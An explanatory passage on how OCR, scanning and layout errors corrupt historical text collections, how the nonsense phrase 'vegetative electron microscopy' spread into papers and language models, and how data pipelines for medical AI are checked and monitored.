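If each character has an independent 2% chance of being misread, 9.6% of five-letter words and 18.3% of ten-letter words would contain an error. A 300-word newspaper article made up of five-letter words would have about 29 wrong words. An exact search for a person whose first name and surname have eight letters each would miss 28% of the mentions.

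Recognition errors tend to cluster, so two systems with the same character error rate (CER) can get different numbers of words wrong. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on 90 pages of printed Ancient Greek. Kraken, a conventional OCR program, and LightOnOCR, a vision-language model, both had a median CER of 4.1%, but Kraken's median word error rate (WER) was 11.7% and LightOnOCR's was 17.8%. Kraken transcribed 53% of the lines without error, compared with 27% for LightOnOCR.

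### The long s in Google Books

Until the early 19th century, printers used two forms of the letter s. Language Log's *More on "culturomics"* explains that the modern form appeared at the end of a word, while a long s (ſ), which looks much like an f, appeared at the beginning or in the middle. OCR software that cannot recognize the long s reads it as an f.

This error became famous through the Google Books Ngram Viewer, a website that plots how often words occur in scanned books from each year. LibraryThing's *Romeo and Juliet, with—Get your mind out the gutter!* (2010), a blog post from the week the viewer launched, noted that a swear word beginning with f seemed more popular in 1725 than in 2010. The books actually contained "suck".

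That result was absurd enough to attract attention, but most distortions are less obvious. Suppose authors use "case" 1,000 times a year in both 1780 and 1830, and the software misreads 60% of the long s's:

| | 1780 | 1830 |
|---|---|---|
| Real uses of "case" | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Counted as "case" | 400 | 1,000 |
| Counted as "cafe" | 600 | 0 |

A researcher would conclude that "case" became two and a half times as common in 50 years, although only the typeface changed. A spell-checker would catch "beft" for "best" but not "cafe" for "case", because "cafe" is a real word. Words without an s, such as "paper", would still be counted correctly, so comparing "paper" with "case" would also give a wrong result.

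Google acknowledges in its description of the Ngram Viewer that its OCR was worse when it compiled the first data in 2009, and that it often read "best" as "beft" in books from before the 19th century. The versions from 2012, 2019 and later have better OCR. Google's evidence is a graph of "beft" in all four versions, but it does not publish an error rate. It also leaves out books with poor OCR, which removes many errors but may remove more old and badly printed books than modern ones.

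Google keeps earlier versions of the data available so that existing links still work, and a graph from the 2009 version still contains errors that were later corrected. The current version changes as the OCR improves, so the same search can produce a different curve a year later. The Ngram Viewer omits words and phrases that occur in fewer than 40 books, so if an OCR misspelling is that rare, the misread uses do not show up under any spelling.

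The long s still causes errors in other collections. In *Interning in the ISAW Library*, Burns and Liu (2026) describe the correction of scanned Latin texts, where confusion between f and s was among the most common mistakes. Burns notes that repositories used for large language models also contain such texts.

Better training material can greatly reduce errors. Karamolegkou and colleagues also compared Kraken with Tesseract, another conventional program, on Arabic books from the 19th and 20th centuries. The Kraken model was trained on similar books, while Tesseract was trained mainly on modern or artificially generated print. Kraken had a median character error rate (CER) of 3.1%, compared with 24.6% for Tesseract. The programs differ in other ways too, but the researchers attribute the gap to the training data.

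### Research based on imperfect text

Eighteenth-century books offer a good test of how such errors affect research, because part of one large collection exists in two versions. Gale's Eighteenth Century Collections Online (ECCO) contains more than 200,000 items with OCR text, and the Text Creation Partnership had people type out some of the same books. Hill and Hengchen (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of dirty OCR on historical text analysis*, used the two versions to examine four common methods, including attributing texts to authors and studying which words occur together.

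The harm depends on the kind of analysis. Topic models, which group words that tend to occur in the same documents, can tolerate many errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Embedding-based Topic Models to OCR Noise* (2024) summarises a study of eighteenth-century texts in which topics from OCR text closely matched those from clean text. In another study it cites, errors made the topics less coherent but hardly affected their stability. This is probably because a topic depends on many words, and enough of them are still read correctly even if the software misreads one in ten.

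Counts of specific features are more sensitive to OCR errors. *Effect of data quality on the automated identification of register features* compared how often certain grammatical and other linguistic features appeared in the two versions of ECCO. For most features, the counts became less accurate as OCR quality fell. Linguistic DNA, a project on how concepts developed, had planned to include all of ECCO. Its *Experimenting with the imperfect* (2016) explains why comparing the two versions led the researchers to use the typed books instead, which were more accurate but far fewer.

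Gale has since replaced ECCO's text. Houghton (2023) reports in *Quantifying the Impact of the ECCO Remediation Project* that the company released new OCR text for ECCO and the Times Digital Archive in May 2023, after more than a year's work. Findings based on the earlier text may therefore change if someone repeats the analysis on the new text.

Newspapers are often harder to read than books because of their small type and worn paper. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports a character error rate of 3.66% for Apple's text recognition on a collection of historical newspapers. If errors were independent, about 17% of five-letter words would contain at least one. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) warns that even modest error rates can make words impossible to find. A historian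 who searches for a person's name and gets no results may then conclude that the newspaper never mentioned them.

### Scanners that changed numbers

A scanner can change digits before OCR starts. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, David Kriesel describes a construction plan that he scanned on a Xerox WorkCentre in July 2013. The scan gave one room an area of about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it only 14. The same machine had also changed a 65 to an 85 in a table of costs. One model made the same errors in every scan, while another produced different numbers each time.

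This was a compression fault, not a mistake by a trained model. Kriesel had switched off text recognition, and the numbers were wrong in the scanned image itself. The scanners saved pages in JBIG2, an image format for scanned text. Software that writes this format can cut the page into small patches, usually about the size of a character, and group those that look alike. It then stores one patch from each group and uses it in place of the others. This saves space because a page may contain hundreds of nearly identical e's.

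Small versions of 6 and 8 show how this can go wrong:

```
  6         8
.###.     .###.
#....     #...#
#....     #...#
####.     .###.
#...#     #...#
#...#     #...#
.###.     .###.
```

They agree in 32 of 35 pixels, or 91%. If the software treats patches as identical when at least 90% of their pixels agree, it may store only the 8 and print it in place of the 6. A stricter limit would prevent this but would also reject many genuine matches, since specks of dirt make two scans of the same digit differ. (The example is simplified. Scanned characters have more pixels, and Kriesel could not inspect Xerox's matching rule.)

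JBIG2 also allows a safe version of this method, in which the software stores the differences between each original patch and its substitute. In the example, it would record the three differing pixels and restore the 6. Kriesel concluded that Xerox's software had left out this step.

The false digit looked sharp because it was a real digit from elsewhere on the page, with the right font and size. Ordinary image compression usually blurs a character when it removes too much detail, which warns the reader. Here, readers could not tell from a digit's legibility whether it was correct.

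Xerox initially said that users would have to change two settings to cause the error, according to a correction in HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel*. But Kriesel reproduced it at the compression level Xerox recommended and at a higher resolution than the factory setting. On 12 August 2013, Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could affect every compression level. Hundreds of thousands of machines needed an update.

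The update stopped new errors, but it could not repair old files, because they no longer contained the original image patches. Kriesel suspected that many machines never received the update, since Xerox had no central list of customers. Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archiving in March 2015. Nobody knows how many documents contain false numbers. Companies told Kriesel that they had serious problems, but he does not name the companies or report a specific accident.

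Even a perfect OCR program would copy the false 85 from such a scan, and someone who checked the extracted number against the scan would find that they matched. Checking the paper original would reveal the error, and a contradiction with other numbers might too. Kriesel noticed the false room size because it did not fit the plan, and the false cost because such tables normally list amounts in ascending order. A list of unrelated measurements would contain no such clue. *A New Source of Data Errors* (2014), a mathematician's blog post about the case, adds scanning and photocopying to three established sources of error in numerical data.

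### Gains from vision-language models

Recent vision-language models often read old documents more accurately than conventional OCR programs. Gardella and colleagues tested both kinds on 175 pages from a Uruguayan archive, mostly typed reports from the dictatorship of 1973–1985. The microfilm scans are noisy and have only black and white pixels. Every vision-language model tested had a lower median word error rate than every conventional program. The lowest median was 5.0% for a vision-language model and 22.4% for a conventional program.

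Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026), in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, compared two models on about 10,000 lines of English print from the early 18th century onwards. They had trained both further on old print, including the long s. One was Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, and the other was TrOCR, a smaller model made for OCR. The best character error rates in these studies were:

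| Material | Vision-language model | Specialised OCR program |
|---|---|---|
| Uruguayan documents | 1.7% (Qwen 3.6) | 5.7% (DocTR) |
| Old English print | 0.6% (Qwen2.5-VL) | 1.1% (TrOCR) |
| Ancient Greek editions | 4.1% (LightOnOCR) | 4.1% (Kraken) |
| Arabic books | 10.5% (olmOCR) | 3.1% (Kraken) |

(The English figures are averages and the others are medians.)

The advantage disappears in the last two rows, where Kraken was trained on the same kind of book. An archive with a uniform collection and enough transcribed examples may therefore do better with a specialised program, while a general model is attractive for varied or badly preserved material. On black-and-white scans, for instance, TrOCR's CER rose from 0.8% to 1.5%, while Qwen2.5-VL's rose only from 0.5% to 0.8%. Part of TrOCR's disadvantage may come from its preprocessing, which resizes every line to a fixed size and can distort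 long ones.

A low median error rate can also coincide with occasional severe failures. Qwen 3.6 had the lowest median CER on the Uruguayan pages, but its average was 11.2%, slightly worse than DocTR's 10.2%. Some models skipped large parts of a page or repeated the same characters until they reached their output limit. Readers can easily spot the repetition but may miss a skipped paragraph, because the remaining text still reads normally.

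### Plausible words instead of visible garbage

Conventional OCR often makes obvious errors. For example, TrOCR misread "see Lords" in an index as "see hards". Qwen2.5-VL turned "rigorously enforced" into "merely enforced", which is grammatical but has a different meaning. It also modernised old spellings, such as changing "antient" to "ancient", although the researchers wanted the original forms.

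Gardella and colleagues found more serious changes in the Uruguayan documents. Models replaced the names of people and countries with other names, often where the page was perfectly legible, and added names to lists. For a region with no readable text, most of the models shown in the paper invented words, even though they were instructed to mark such places as illegible. The invented words differed between models, which suggests that the models were guessing.

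Replacing one name with another barely changes the character error rate (CER). If a model changes "Perez" to "Gomez" on a page of 2,000 characters, it substitutes three characters and adds 0.15 percentage points to the CER. But the change may put the wrong person's name in an accusation, which is especially serious here because investigators use the archive to document human rights abuses.

However, vision-language models do not always replace words with other real words. Karamolegkou and colleagues calculated what share of misread words matched a word in a dictionary:

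| | Ancient Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Five vision-language models together | 27.2% | 44.5% |
| Tesseract | 21.2% | 34.3% |
| Kraken | 17.1% | 21.9% |

In both languages, more than half of the vision-language models' misreadings were still non-words. In Greek, real-word errors made up 16.3% of LightOnOCR's misreadings, a lower share than Kraken's. In the English test, the overall share of real-word errors also did not differ clearly between the two models. The difference is therefore one of degree, and it varies by model and language.

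Karamolegkou and colleagues tested how far the models rely on expected words by printing texts with scrambled letters and asking for an exact copy. Scrambling raised the median character error rate by 11 to 42 percentage points for the vision-language models, but by only 3 to 6 points for the conventional programs. Changing the order of intact words had little effect. The models may have turned the nonsense into real words, or they may have had trouble with unfamiliar letter sequences.

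In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses page images strongly, repaired "ayreadl" to read "already". On pages of random letters, its precision fell from 88% to 20% in its most compressed mode, and from 98% to 62% in a mode that keeps more detail. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional program that works in separate stages, lost only 5 points. MinerU also works in separate stages, but it scored below 10% because its layout analysis treated the whole page as one block.

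These results suggest being especially careful with names, reference numbers and codes, because the surrounding text gives little help in reading them and a plausible guess can easily be wrong.

### Finding errors that look correct

A system that makes fewer errors can leave more of them undetected. Suppose a conventional program misreads 100 words and a vision-language model misreads 60, with the same shares of real-word errors as Kraken and the vision-language models had, respectively, in Arabic. A spell-checker that catches every non-word would miss about 22 of the program's errors and 27 of the model's. If the model misread only 40 words, the spell-checker would miss about 18. A collection's managers therefore need to know how many errors there are and how many of them are real words.

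Simple quality checks mostly count words that are visibly malformed. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of 3.1 billion words of old Polish text for training language models. Its developers searched for words with a stray symbol, a digit attached to a letter, a capital after a lowercase letter, or at least four letters and no vowel. These rules flagged 1.83% of the words in the scanned books and 0.26% in a carefully transcribed collection, and the developers used the difference to estimate that OCR had corrupted 1.57% of the words. But a misreading like "cafe" for "case", or even "beft" for "best", would pass all four rules, so the true share of misread words is probably higher, though the figure is useful for comparing documents.

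Language models can also correct text that another program has extracted. On the historical newspapers, large models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro improved the results, while the smaller Qwen3 32B raised the CER of Apple's output from 3.66% to 4.80%, partly because it added text. Karamolegkou and colleagues had a model correct the output of all seven of their systems without seeing the page, so it could only choose likely words and could not check them against the print. Four of the seven improved significantly in Greek, but six became significantly worse in Arabic.

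Some archives accept obvious gaps in their transcripts to avoid adding plausible but invented text. *Lighthouse* (2026), a project that builds a digital assistant for civil rights archives, had 19,504 documents, many of them handwritten, with poor OCR transcripts. The transcript of one printed page contained only two words. The developers kept the old transcripts and corrected common errors rather than generate new transcripts with a vision-language model, because they thought losing information was better than adding false claims to the historical record.

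## "Vegetative electron microscopy": a column-reading error that reached language models and journals

Software can also produce false text from a scan when it reads every letter correctly. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" arose when software joined words from two neighbouring columns. No such method exists, but the phrase later appeared in scientific papers and in the output of language models. Biologists call a bacterium vegetative when it is growing rather than dormant. Electron microscopy makes images with a beam of electrons, and its most familiar form, scanning electron microscopy (SEM), moves the beam across a surface point by point.

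### How software chooses the next line

Layout analysis typically draws a box around each line of print and records the line's distance from the left edge and the top of the page. On a one-column page, sorting the lines by distance from the top puts them in the right order. On a two-column page, the software first has to find the white strip between the columns and assign each line to a column. It then sorts the lines by column, and from top to bottom within each column. If it misses the strip, it reads straight across the page.

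A narrow gap between columns, a tilted scan or specks of dirt can cause software to read straight across two columns. Always reading down each column would not solve the problem, because the rows of a table run across the page.

The following sketch uses two passages from a 1959 article, which readers quoted under a report by Retraction Watch, a news site about withdrawn papers, entitled *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* (2025). The line breaks are simplified:

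```
It is by no means certain       |  examined the effect by means of
what happens to the vegetative  |  electron microscopy ...
cell wall ...                   |
```

One column contains the phrase "the vegetative cell wall", and the next refers to an effect examined "by means of electron microscopy". Software that reads across the columns instead of down them produces "what happens to the vegetative electron microscopy".

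A spell-checker finds nothing wrong with this line, and more advanced tools might miss it too. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large collection of training text and a model, trained on about 1,000 documents with hand-labelled errors, that marks individual tokens as likely OCR errors. Each token in a line joined across columns is correct by itself, so such a tool would have to detect that the words do not fit together.

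Complex page layouts still cause errors in newer transcription software. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) tested language models on historical Russian texts and found that layout complexity was among the best predictors of errors. Only the top models handled it well.

### From the old scans to 22 papers

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the column error to scans of two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. Decades later, the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. A Retraction Watch reader also found it in the abstract of a 2020 paper, and another reader noticed that it was in the web version of that abstract but not in the PDF.

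The phrase attracted attention in November 2022, when a Russian chemist commented on it on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published papers. The chemist had seen it in a paper published that year in Springer Nature's *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*, and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers. Magazinov found several more examples through Google Scholar, mostly in papers by authors from Iran. He suggested that the phrase came from the 1959 article, and that an AI model had picked it up and put it into text that people then copied into other papers.

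By 15 April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase, according to Snoswell and colleagues. This is only a rough count of the papers that misuse it, because a search for the phrase also finds the 1959 article, whose printed text does not contain it.

### A retraction, two corrections and a defence

Springer Nature retracted the 2022 paper in 2024. Its notice listed "nonstandard phrases" along with compromised peer review and irrelevant references, so "vegetative electron microscopy" was at most one of several reasons. Nicholas Wise, a researcher at Cambridge, had matched the paper to an advertisement offering authorship for sale. When Retraction Watch published its report, this was the only paper with the phrase that had been retracted.

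Another publisher, MDPI, corrected a paper instead. It changed "vegetative electron microscopy" to "scanning electron microscopy" and removed some irrelevant citations.

When the phrase appeared in a February 2024 review of cellulose from agricultural waste, Elsevier at first defended it. The company told Retraction Watch that the editor-in-chief accepted it as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov objected that the sentence was about cellulose made by bacteria, which is hardly a vegetative structure. The sentence also summarised an earlier study, which had used scanning electron microscopy, according to a commenter on the Language Hat blog post *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*. Elsevier's explanation was therefore probably wrong, and by April 2025 the company had issued a correction.

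### What the models produced

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the two old papers and checking whether they continued with the phrase or with something sensible. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

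For a version of GPT-3.5, the researchers also show the probabilities. The 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction. A language model calculates such figures token by token. If each word is one token, the probability of a two-word continuation is

P(w₁, w₂ | text so far) = P(w₁ | text so far) × P(w₂ | text so far, w₁).

Suppose a text ends in "vegetative". If the model gives "electron" a probability of 0.50 and then "microscopy" 0.88, the probability of "electron microscopy" is 0.44. If it gives "cell" 0.40 and then "wall" 0.50, the probability of the correct continuation, "cell wall", is 0.20. The ratio of the two is 2.2. It would be the same if the probabilities were 0.0044 and 0.0020, so the ratio alone does not show how often a model would write "vegetative electron microscopy".

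The test shows that these models can produce the phrase, but the prompts made it unusually likely. In a simplified picture, a model estimates the probability of the next word from how often that word followed similar text in training. Few documents contain the sentences of a 1959 article about bacteria. If the only copy in the training data is the faulty scan, "electron" follows "vegetative" there every time. A scientist who asks for help with a paper on cellulose gives the model a very different context. Suppose the training data contain a million descriptions of such work with "scanning electron microscopy" and 20 with "vegetative electron microscopy". The model would then estimate the probability of the false version at about 1 in 50,000.

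To test the suspected harm more directly, researchers could have models write or translate the methods section of an ordinary paper, then count how often the phrase appears. Snoswell and colleagues do not report such a test, or how many prompts they used. The newest models they name date from 2024, so their results do not show whether 2026 models still make the error.

### The route through Common Crawl

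Snoswell and colleagues compared what they knew about the models' training data and concluded that GPT-3 had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. They could make this connection because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper, according to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*. The article also says the team had "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory, but that overstates the evidence.

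GPT-3 differs from GPT-2 in size as well as training data. It has 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many, and larger models are generally better at memorising rare passages. The phrase could therefore have been in GPT-2's training data without GPT-2 memorising it. BERT is an even less direct comparison because it was designed to fill gaps in a text rather than continue one.

Even if the phrase reached the models through Common Crawl, it may not have come from the old scans. The papers from 2017 and 2019 predate GPT-3 and could also have been in the collection. When given snippets of the old text, the models continued them as the faulty scans did, which makes the scans a more likely source. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, other possible sources include later papers and PubPeer comments.

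Finding the phrase in the training data would strengthen the case but not settle it. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) examined a public collection of European Union laws that contained many errors the EU had since corrected. It compared a general model with a legal model built from it, which was trained on a larger legal collection that included these texts. The legal model preferred the erroneous version to the corrected one in 53.0% of pairs, and the general model did so in 54.6%, so there was no sign that the legal training had taught the errors. Each error was a tiny part of the training text, which may be why it had no measurable effect.

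### One dot in Farsi

The phrase could have entered the Iranian papers without any language model. In Farsi, "scanning" is *robeshi* and "vegetative" is *royashi*. The written words differ only in that the letter b has one dot below it and the letter y, in this position, has two. Typing y instead of b turns "scanning electron microscopy" into "vegetative electron microscopy", and a correct translation into English preserves the mistake.

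Snoswell and colleagues accept this as the apparent explanation for the papers of 2017 and 2019, which are too early for GPT-3. It also fits the large number of Iranian authors and MDPI's correction to "scanning". A commenter on Language Hat found more direct evidence: many papers print the abbreviation SEM beside the phrase, as in "vegetative electron microscope (SEM)". The S stands for "scanning", so the authors evidently meant scanning electron microscopy. There is no particular reason why a model that had merely joined words from an old article about bacteria would add that abbreviation.

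The abbreviation does not show who made the mistake. The same commenter thought that a human translator would have noticed the mismatch between "vegetative" and the S, whereas translation software might not. Others disagreed, because people overlook obvious mistakes too. Automatic translation could therefore have played a part even in the early papers, though that would be a different error from a chatbot repeating a phrase from a faulty scan.

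The two errors could also have reinforced each other. For example, a translator who doubted the phrase might have searched for it, found the scanned article and concluded that it was a real term. Nobody has shown that this happened.

### Did AI writing spread the phrase?

The phrase appeared more often in the 2020s, when scientists also began to write with language models. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates how common this is from words such as "delve" and "intricate", which models use more often than people did before ChatGPT. Such estimates depend on a guess about how often these words would have appeared without language models, and they cannot show whether AI helped to write any of the 22 papers.

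Widespread AI use is in some ways evidence against a large role for the models. Scanning electron microscopy is routine in many fields, so if models often replaced "scanning" with "vegetative", the phrase would probably have appeared in far more than 22 papers, unless authors and editors caught nearly all of the mistakes.

Copying could also explain the increase. Paper mills, companies that sell fake or plagiarised articles, often reuse templates, so one mistranslation in a template could produce many papers with the phrase. Science Integrity Digest's *The Iranian Plant Paper Mill* (2022) notes that a set of paper-mill articles may contain the same remarkable typo. An honest author could also copy the phrase from a paper without noticing that it makes no sense.

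Paraphrasing software is a less likely source of the phrase. Some authors use it to hide copied text from plagiarism checks, and it replaces established terms with odd synonyms. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), an essay on unreliable research, gives the example "herbal Language Processing" for "Natural Language Processing". But ordinary word replacement does not explain "vegetative electron microscopy", because "vegetative" is not a synonym of "scanning".

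AI writing may have contributed to some of the later papers, but the phrase alone doesn't show that it contributed to a particular one. An investigator would also need the authors' drafts or their exchanges with a chatbot. The Problematic Paper Screener, an automated tool that searches 130 million articles a week, flags the phrase, and Snoswell and colleagues describe the flag as a warning sign of possible AI-generated content. An editor who treats the flag as proof could falsely accuse an author whose paper was badly translated.

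### An error that needs no new equipment

In the mammography and eye-scan cases, developers trained a model on one kind of input, and a different machine or software version later supplied another. Here, the format error happened before training, when the curation pipeline accepted a scrambled page as normal text, and the models apparently learned from it. A user can type a well-formed question on the same system the developers used and still receive the false phrase, so comparing the input software in training and use would find no mismatch.

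A held-out test might even reward the error. Developers often measure how well a language model predicts text held out of training. If this text comes from the same faulty scans, a model that predicts "electron" after "vegetative" scores better than one that predicts "cell".

Better OCR would also not change a model that has already learned the error. Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil", meaning an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce and that is nearly impossible to remove. The comparison fits a finished model, whose weights stay the same until someone trains it further. But developers regularly train new models, and can train them on corrected scans or articles that explain the mistake. The phrase's appearance in several generations of models does not show that it is permanent.

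*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models may repeat factual errors from their training text, and that the later training that turns them into assistants reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions. An obscure laboratory term might rarely come up in that later training, so it could go uncorrected.

An error could last longer if models wrote it into new web pages that later models learned from. The AI researcher François Chollet told Freethink that this kind of feedback is real and will cause more problems as training data include more machine-written text. However, no one has traced this phrase from a model to a published paper and then into another model.

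### Why deleting the phrase would not be enough

A developer could delete every training document that contains "vegetative electron microscopy". This would remove the faulty papers, but also the articles that explain why the phrase is wrong, as Snoswell and colleagues point out. It would also remove the 1959 article, although the printed original is correct and only the digital text needs repair.

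Deleting only the three words would leave the rest of the page scrambled. In the sketch above, the line before the phrase becomes "It is by no means certain examined the effect by means of", which nobody would think to search for. The phrase became known because it sounded like a technical term, but other joined lines from the same page could remain in the data. Reading the page again in the correct column order would repair all of them.

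A keyword filter also works only for errors that somebody has already found. The completion test has the same limitation, because the researchers had to know which phrase to look for. Outside researchers can search public data for suspicious phrases, but Common Crawl contains millions of gigabytes, and many AI companies do not publish details of their training data.

Retractions and corrections do not reliably reach the training data either. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. These estimates come from matched titles and a sample of 145 papers, and an AI model made the judgments. Still, they suggest that a developer who downloads old copies of papers cannot count on getting later notices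 from the publisher.

Labels that identify corrected text could avoid some of the losses from deletion. Gracia showed five language models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages from EU laws. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. When the prompt included each version's date and a note identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly in 99–100% of cases and the smallest in 65%. The task was easy because the labels were in the prompt, and Gracia did not test whether labels in training data would have the same effect. He co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool used in the study.

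## Checks and corrections: what each catches and what it misses

No single check would have caught all the errors described so far. Running a stored photograph through two programs would reveal swapped colours, for example, but not the software update in Aberdeen, which changed the mammograms before Mia received them.

### Reference inputs with known outputs

The preparation software is the easiest part to check, because developers can run the same file through it repeatedly. They save some inputs, record the numbers the training software produces from each one, and then run the same inputs through the software that will prepare data once the model is in use.

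App developers often have to rewrite this software from scratch, and Qiu and colleagues note that developers have no easy way to check that their version matches the original. VGG, a well-known classifier, expects the colours in the order blue, green, red.

Qiu and colleagues' tool, ML-EXray, automates the comparison. It logs the values at each stage of the app, then replays the same data through a reference version. If the app is less accurate, the tool looks for the stage where the values diverge and runs short tests for particular faults. The test for swapped colours exchanges red and blue in the app's output and compares it with the reference again. If the two now match, the colour order was wrong.

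A wrong number range also leaves a recognisable pattern:

| Stored value | Reference software | App |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | −1.000 | 0.000 |
| 128 (grey) | 0.004 | 0.502 |
| 255 (white) | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The app's numbers all equal (reference + 1)/2, so its programmer used the range 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1. A white test image would not have revealed this, because white is 1 in both ranges, so the stored inputs need to include a variety of images. For a language model, they should include unusual inputs such as an empty message, which caused one of the faults on vLLM.

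Qiu and colleagues report that the tool needs fewer than 15 lines of extra code and adds at most 3 milliseconds per image, whereas engineers had previously spent weeks or months on such faults. The tool also found errors in low-precision calculations that the software's developers had not known about.

The comparison depends on a correct reference version, since a fault shared by both versions produces no difference. It also needs a tolerance that is neither too strict nor too loose. Two good decoders can differ by a rounding step, so requiring identical numbers would cause false alarms, but too loose a tolerance could hide a different resizing method. Because the test starts from a stored file, it can't detect a change in the scanner or in the files that arrive later.

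### Metadata, units and value ranges

A program can also check each new file before the model receives it. It can read the device, software version and units from the header, compare them with a list of what the developers tested, and stop if any of them is missing from the header or not on the list. It can also reject values outside the possible range. This range check would often miss a forgotten Sentinel-2 offset, but checking the processing version would catch it.

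However, headers do not always contain enough detail. A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles, and software calculates an image from them using a filter called a kernel. A soft kernel gives a smooth image, while a sharp one gives more detail and more noise. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, compared the two kernel types for 155 lung nodules, using pairs of images calculated from the same scan.

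Changing the kernel shifted a detection model's diameter measurements by 0.27 mm on average. Eight nodules (5.2%) crossed the 6 or 8 mm limits that doctors use to decide on follow-up. In a larger group, 12% of the nodules between 6 and 10 mm crossed a limit. The model's confidence did not change significantly, so a hospital that monitored only confidence would have missed these changes.

Soliman also tried to recognise the type of image from the pixels alone. Four features, including noise and sharpness, separated soft from sharp images with an AUC of about 0.95. On scans of a phantom (a test object), the same four features separated two methods of calculating the image with an AUC of 0.995, although the header listed the kernel as "STANDARD" for both.

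Soliman concludes that metadata cannot reveal the differences that matter to the model. The experiments only partly support this. The nodule sizes changed between two kernels with different names, B30f and B80f, which a header check could probably have told apart. The identical labels occurred in the phantom scans, and Soliman did not test the model on those.

Software can also look for contradictions between an image and its header. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) describes a system for MRI that flags scans whose appearance does not fit their recorded settings. Such a check could find a mislabelled scan, but it would pass a correctly labelled scan from a machine that the model cannot handle.

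### A trial on local data

A trial on a hospital's own images tests every step from the scanner to the decision. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, introduces the algorithms that its radiology department develops. The team first checks that the right images reach the algorithm and that results arrive in time. Volunteer radiologists then try it in their normal work, and the algorithm typically goes into general use at one site before the others.

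Even a small trial can expose a badly set threshold. Suppose a screening service expects a model to recall 10% of women and tries it on 500. By chance, the observed rate will usually lie within

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500),

which is 7.4% to 12.6%. A rate of nearly 48%, like Mia's in Aberdeen, would be obvious without a single diagnosis.

Missed cancers are much harder to find. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, a trial of 500 would include about four, too few to measure sensitivity. A model that scores cancers too low, as ProFound AI did on the Philips machine in Switzerland, could therefore still look good in the trial.

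Developers sometimes simulate a change by altering old images instead of waiting for new ones, but the altered images may not match what a real change would produce. Soliman's simulated kernel shifted the measured diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real kernel did, but changed the fine texture of the images far less. A trial with real images avoids this problem, but its result applies only to the equipment in use at the time.

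### Logs of versions and weekly counts

Once an AI model is in use, the simplest safeguard is to record the scanner's model, software version and settings with every result. Kumar and Blaivas recommend keeping an inventory of AI models and recording which version contributed to each examination.

Recording the scanner's software version is becoming more important in CT because some scanners now use neural networks to calculate the image. In *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Qurashi (2026) warns that these networks can change how well other AI tools perform on the image. The review calls for clear procedures for tracking versions and returning to conventional image calculation when necessary.

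At the Mayo Clinic, monitoring software sends an alert when images arrive from a new scanner model or when a numerical setting falls outside the range seen before. The team also counts how often each of its 17 algorithms runs. One week, the count for an algorithm that maps nerve-fibre tracts in the brain dropped to zero. Cook and colleagues found that someone had changed the name of an image series, so the routing software no longer recognised it. Staff ran the algorithm on request until the team updated the routing rules.

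A count of zero is easy to notice, but if only one of several scanners had used the new name, the count would have dipped, as it could in a quiet week. A log doesn't show whether a new version affects the model's answers, and it misses changes that nobody records.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that monitoring of radiology AI often depends on informal user complaints, occasional audits and incident reports.

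### Statistical tests for changed inputs or scores

Statistical tests can find changes that no log records by comparing recent data with a reference set from a period when the model worked as intended. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an early systematic comparison of such tests. They used small pictures of digits and everyday objects, and added noise to some, rotated some or removed examples of one class.

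Most of the methods reduce each picture to a few numbers before the comparison. The best one overall used the class probabilities that the model had already calculated. For each class, it measured

Z = max |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|,

where F(z) is the share of pictures with a probability of z or less, and the maximum is over all values of z. If 90% of the reference pictures score 0.30 or less, but only 70% of the new ones do, the gap at that point is 0.20. The test, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, raises an alarm if the largest gap is greater than chance would plausibly produce.

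The share of changes it detected depended on their size and on the number of new pictures:

| New pictures | All changes | Small changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 100% |

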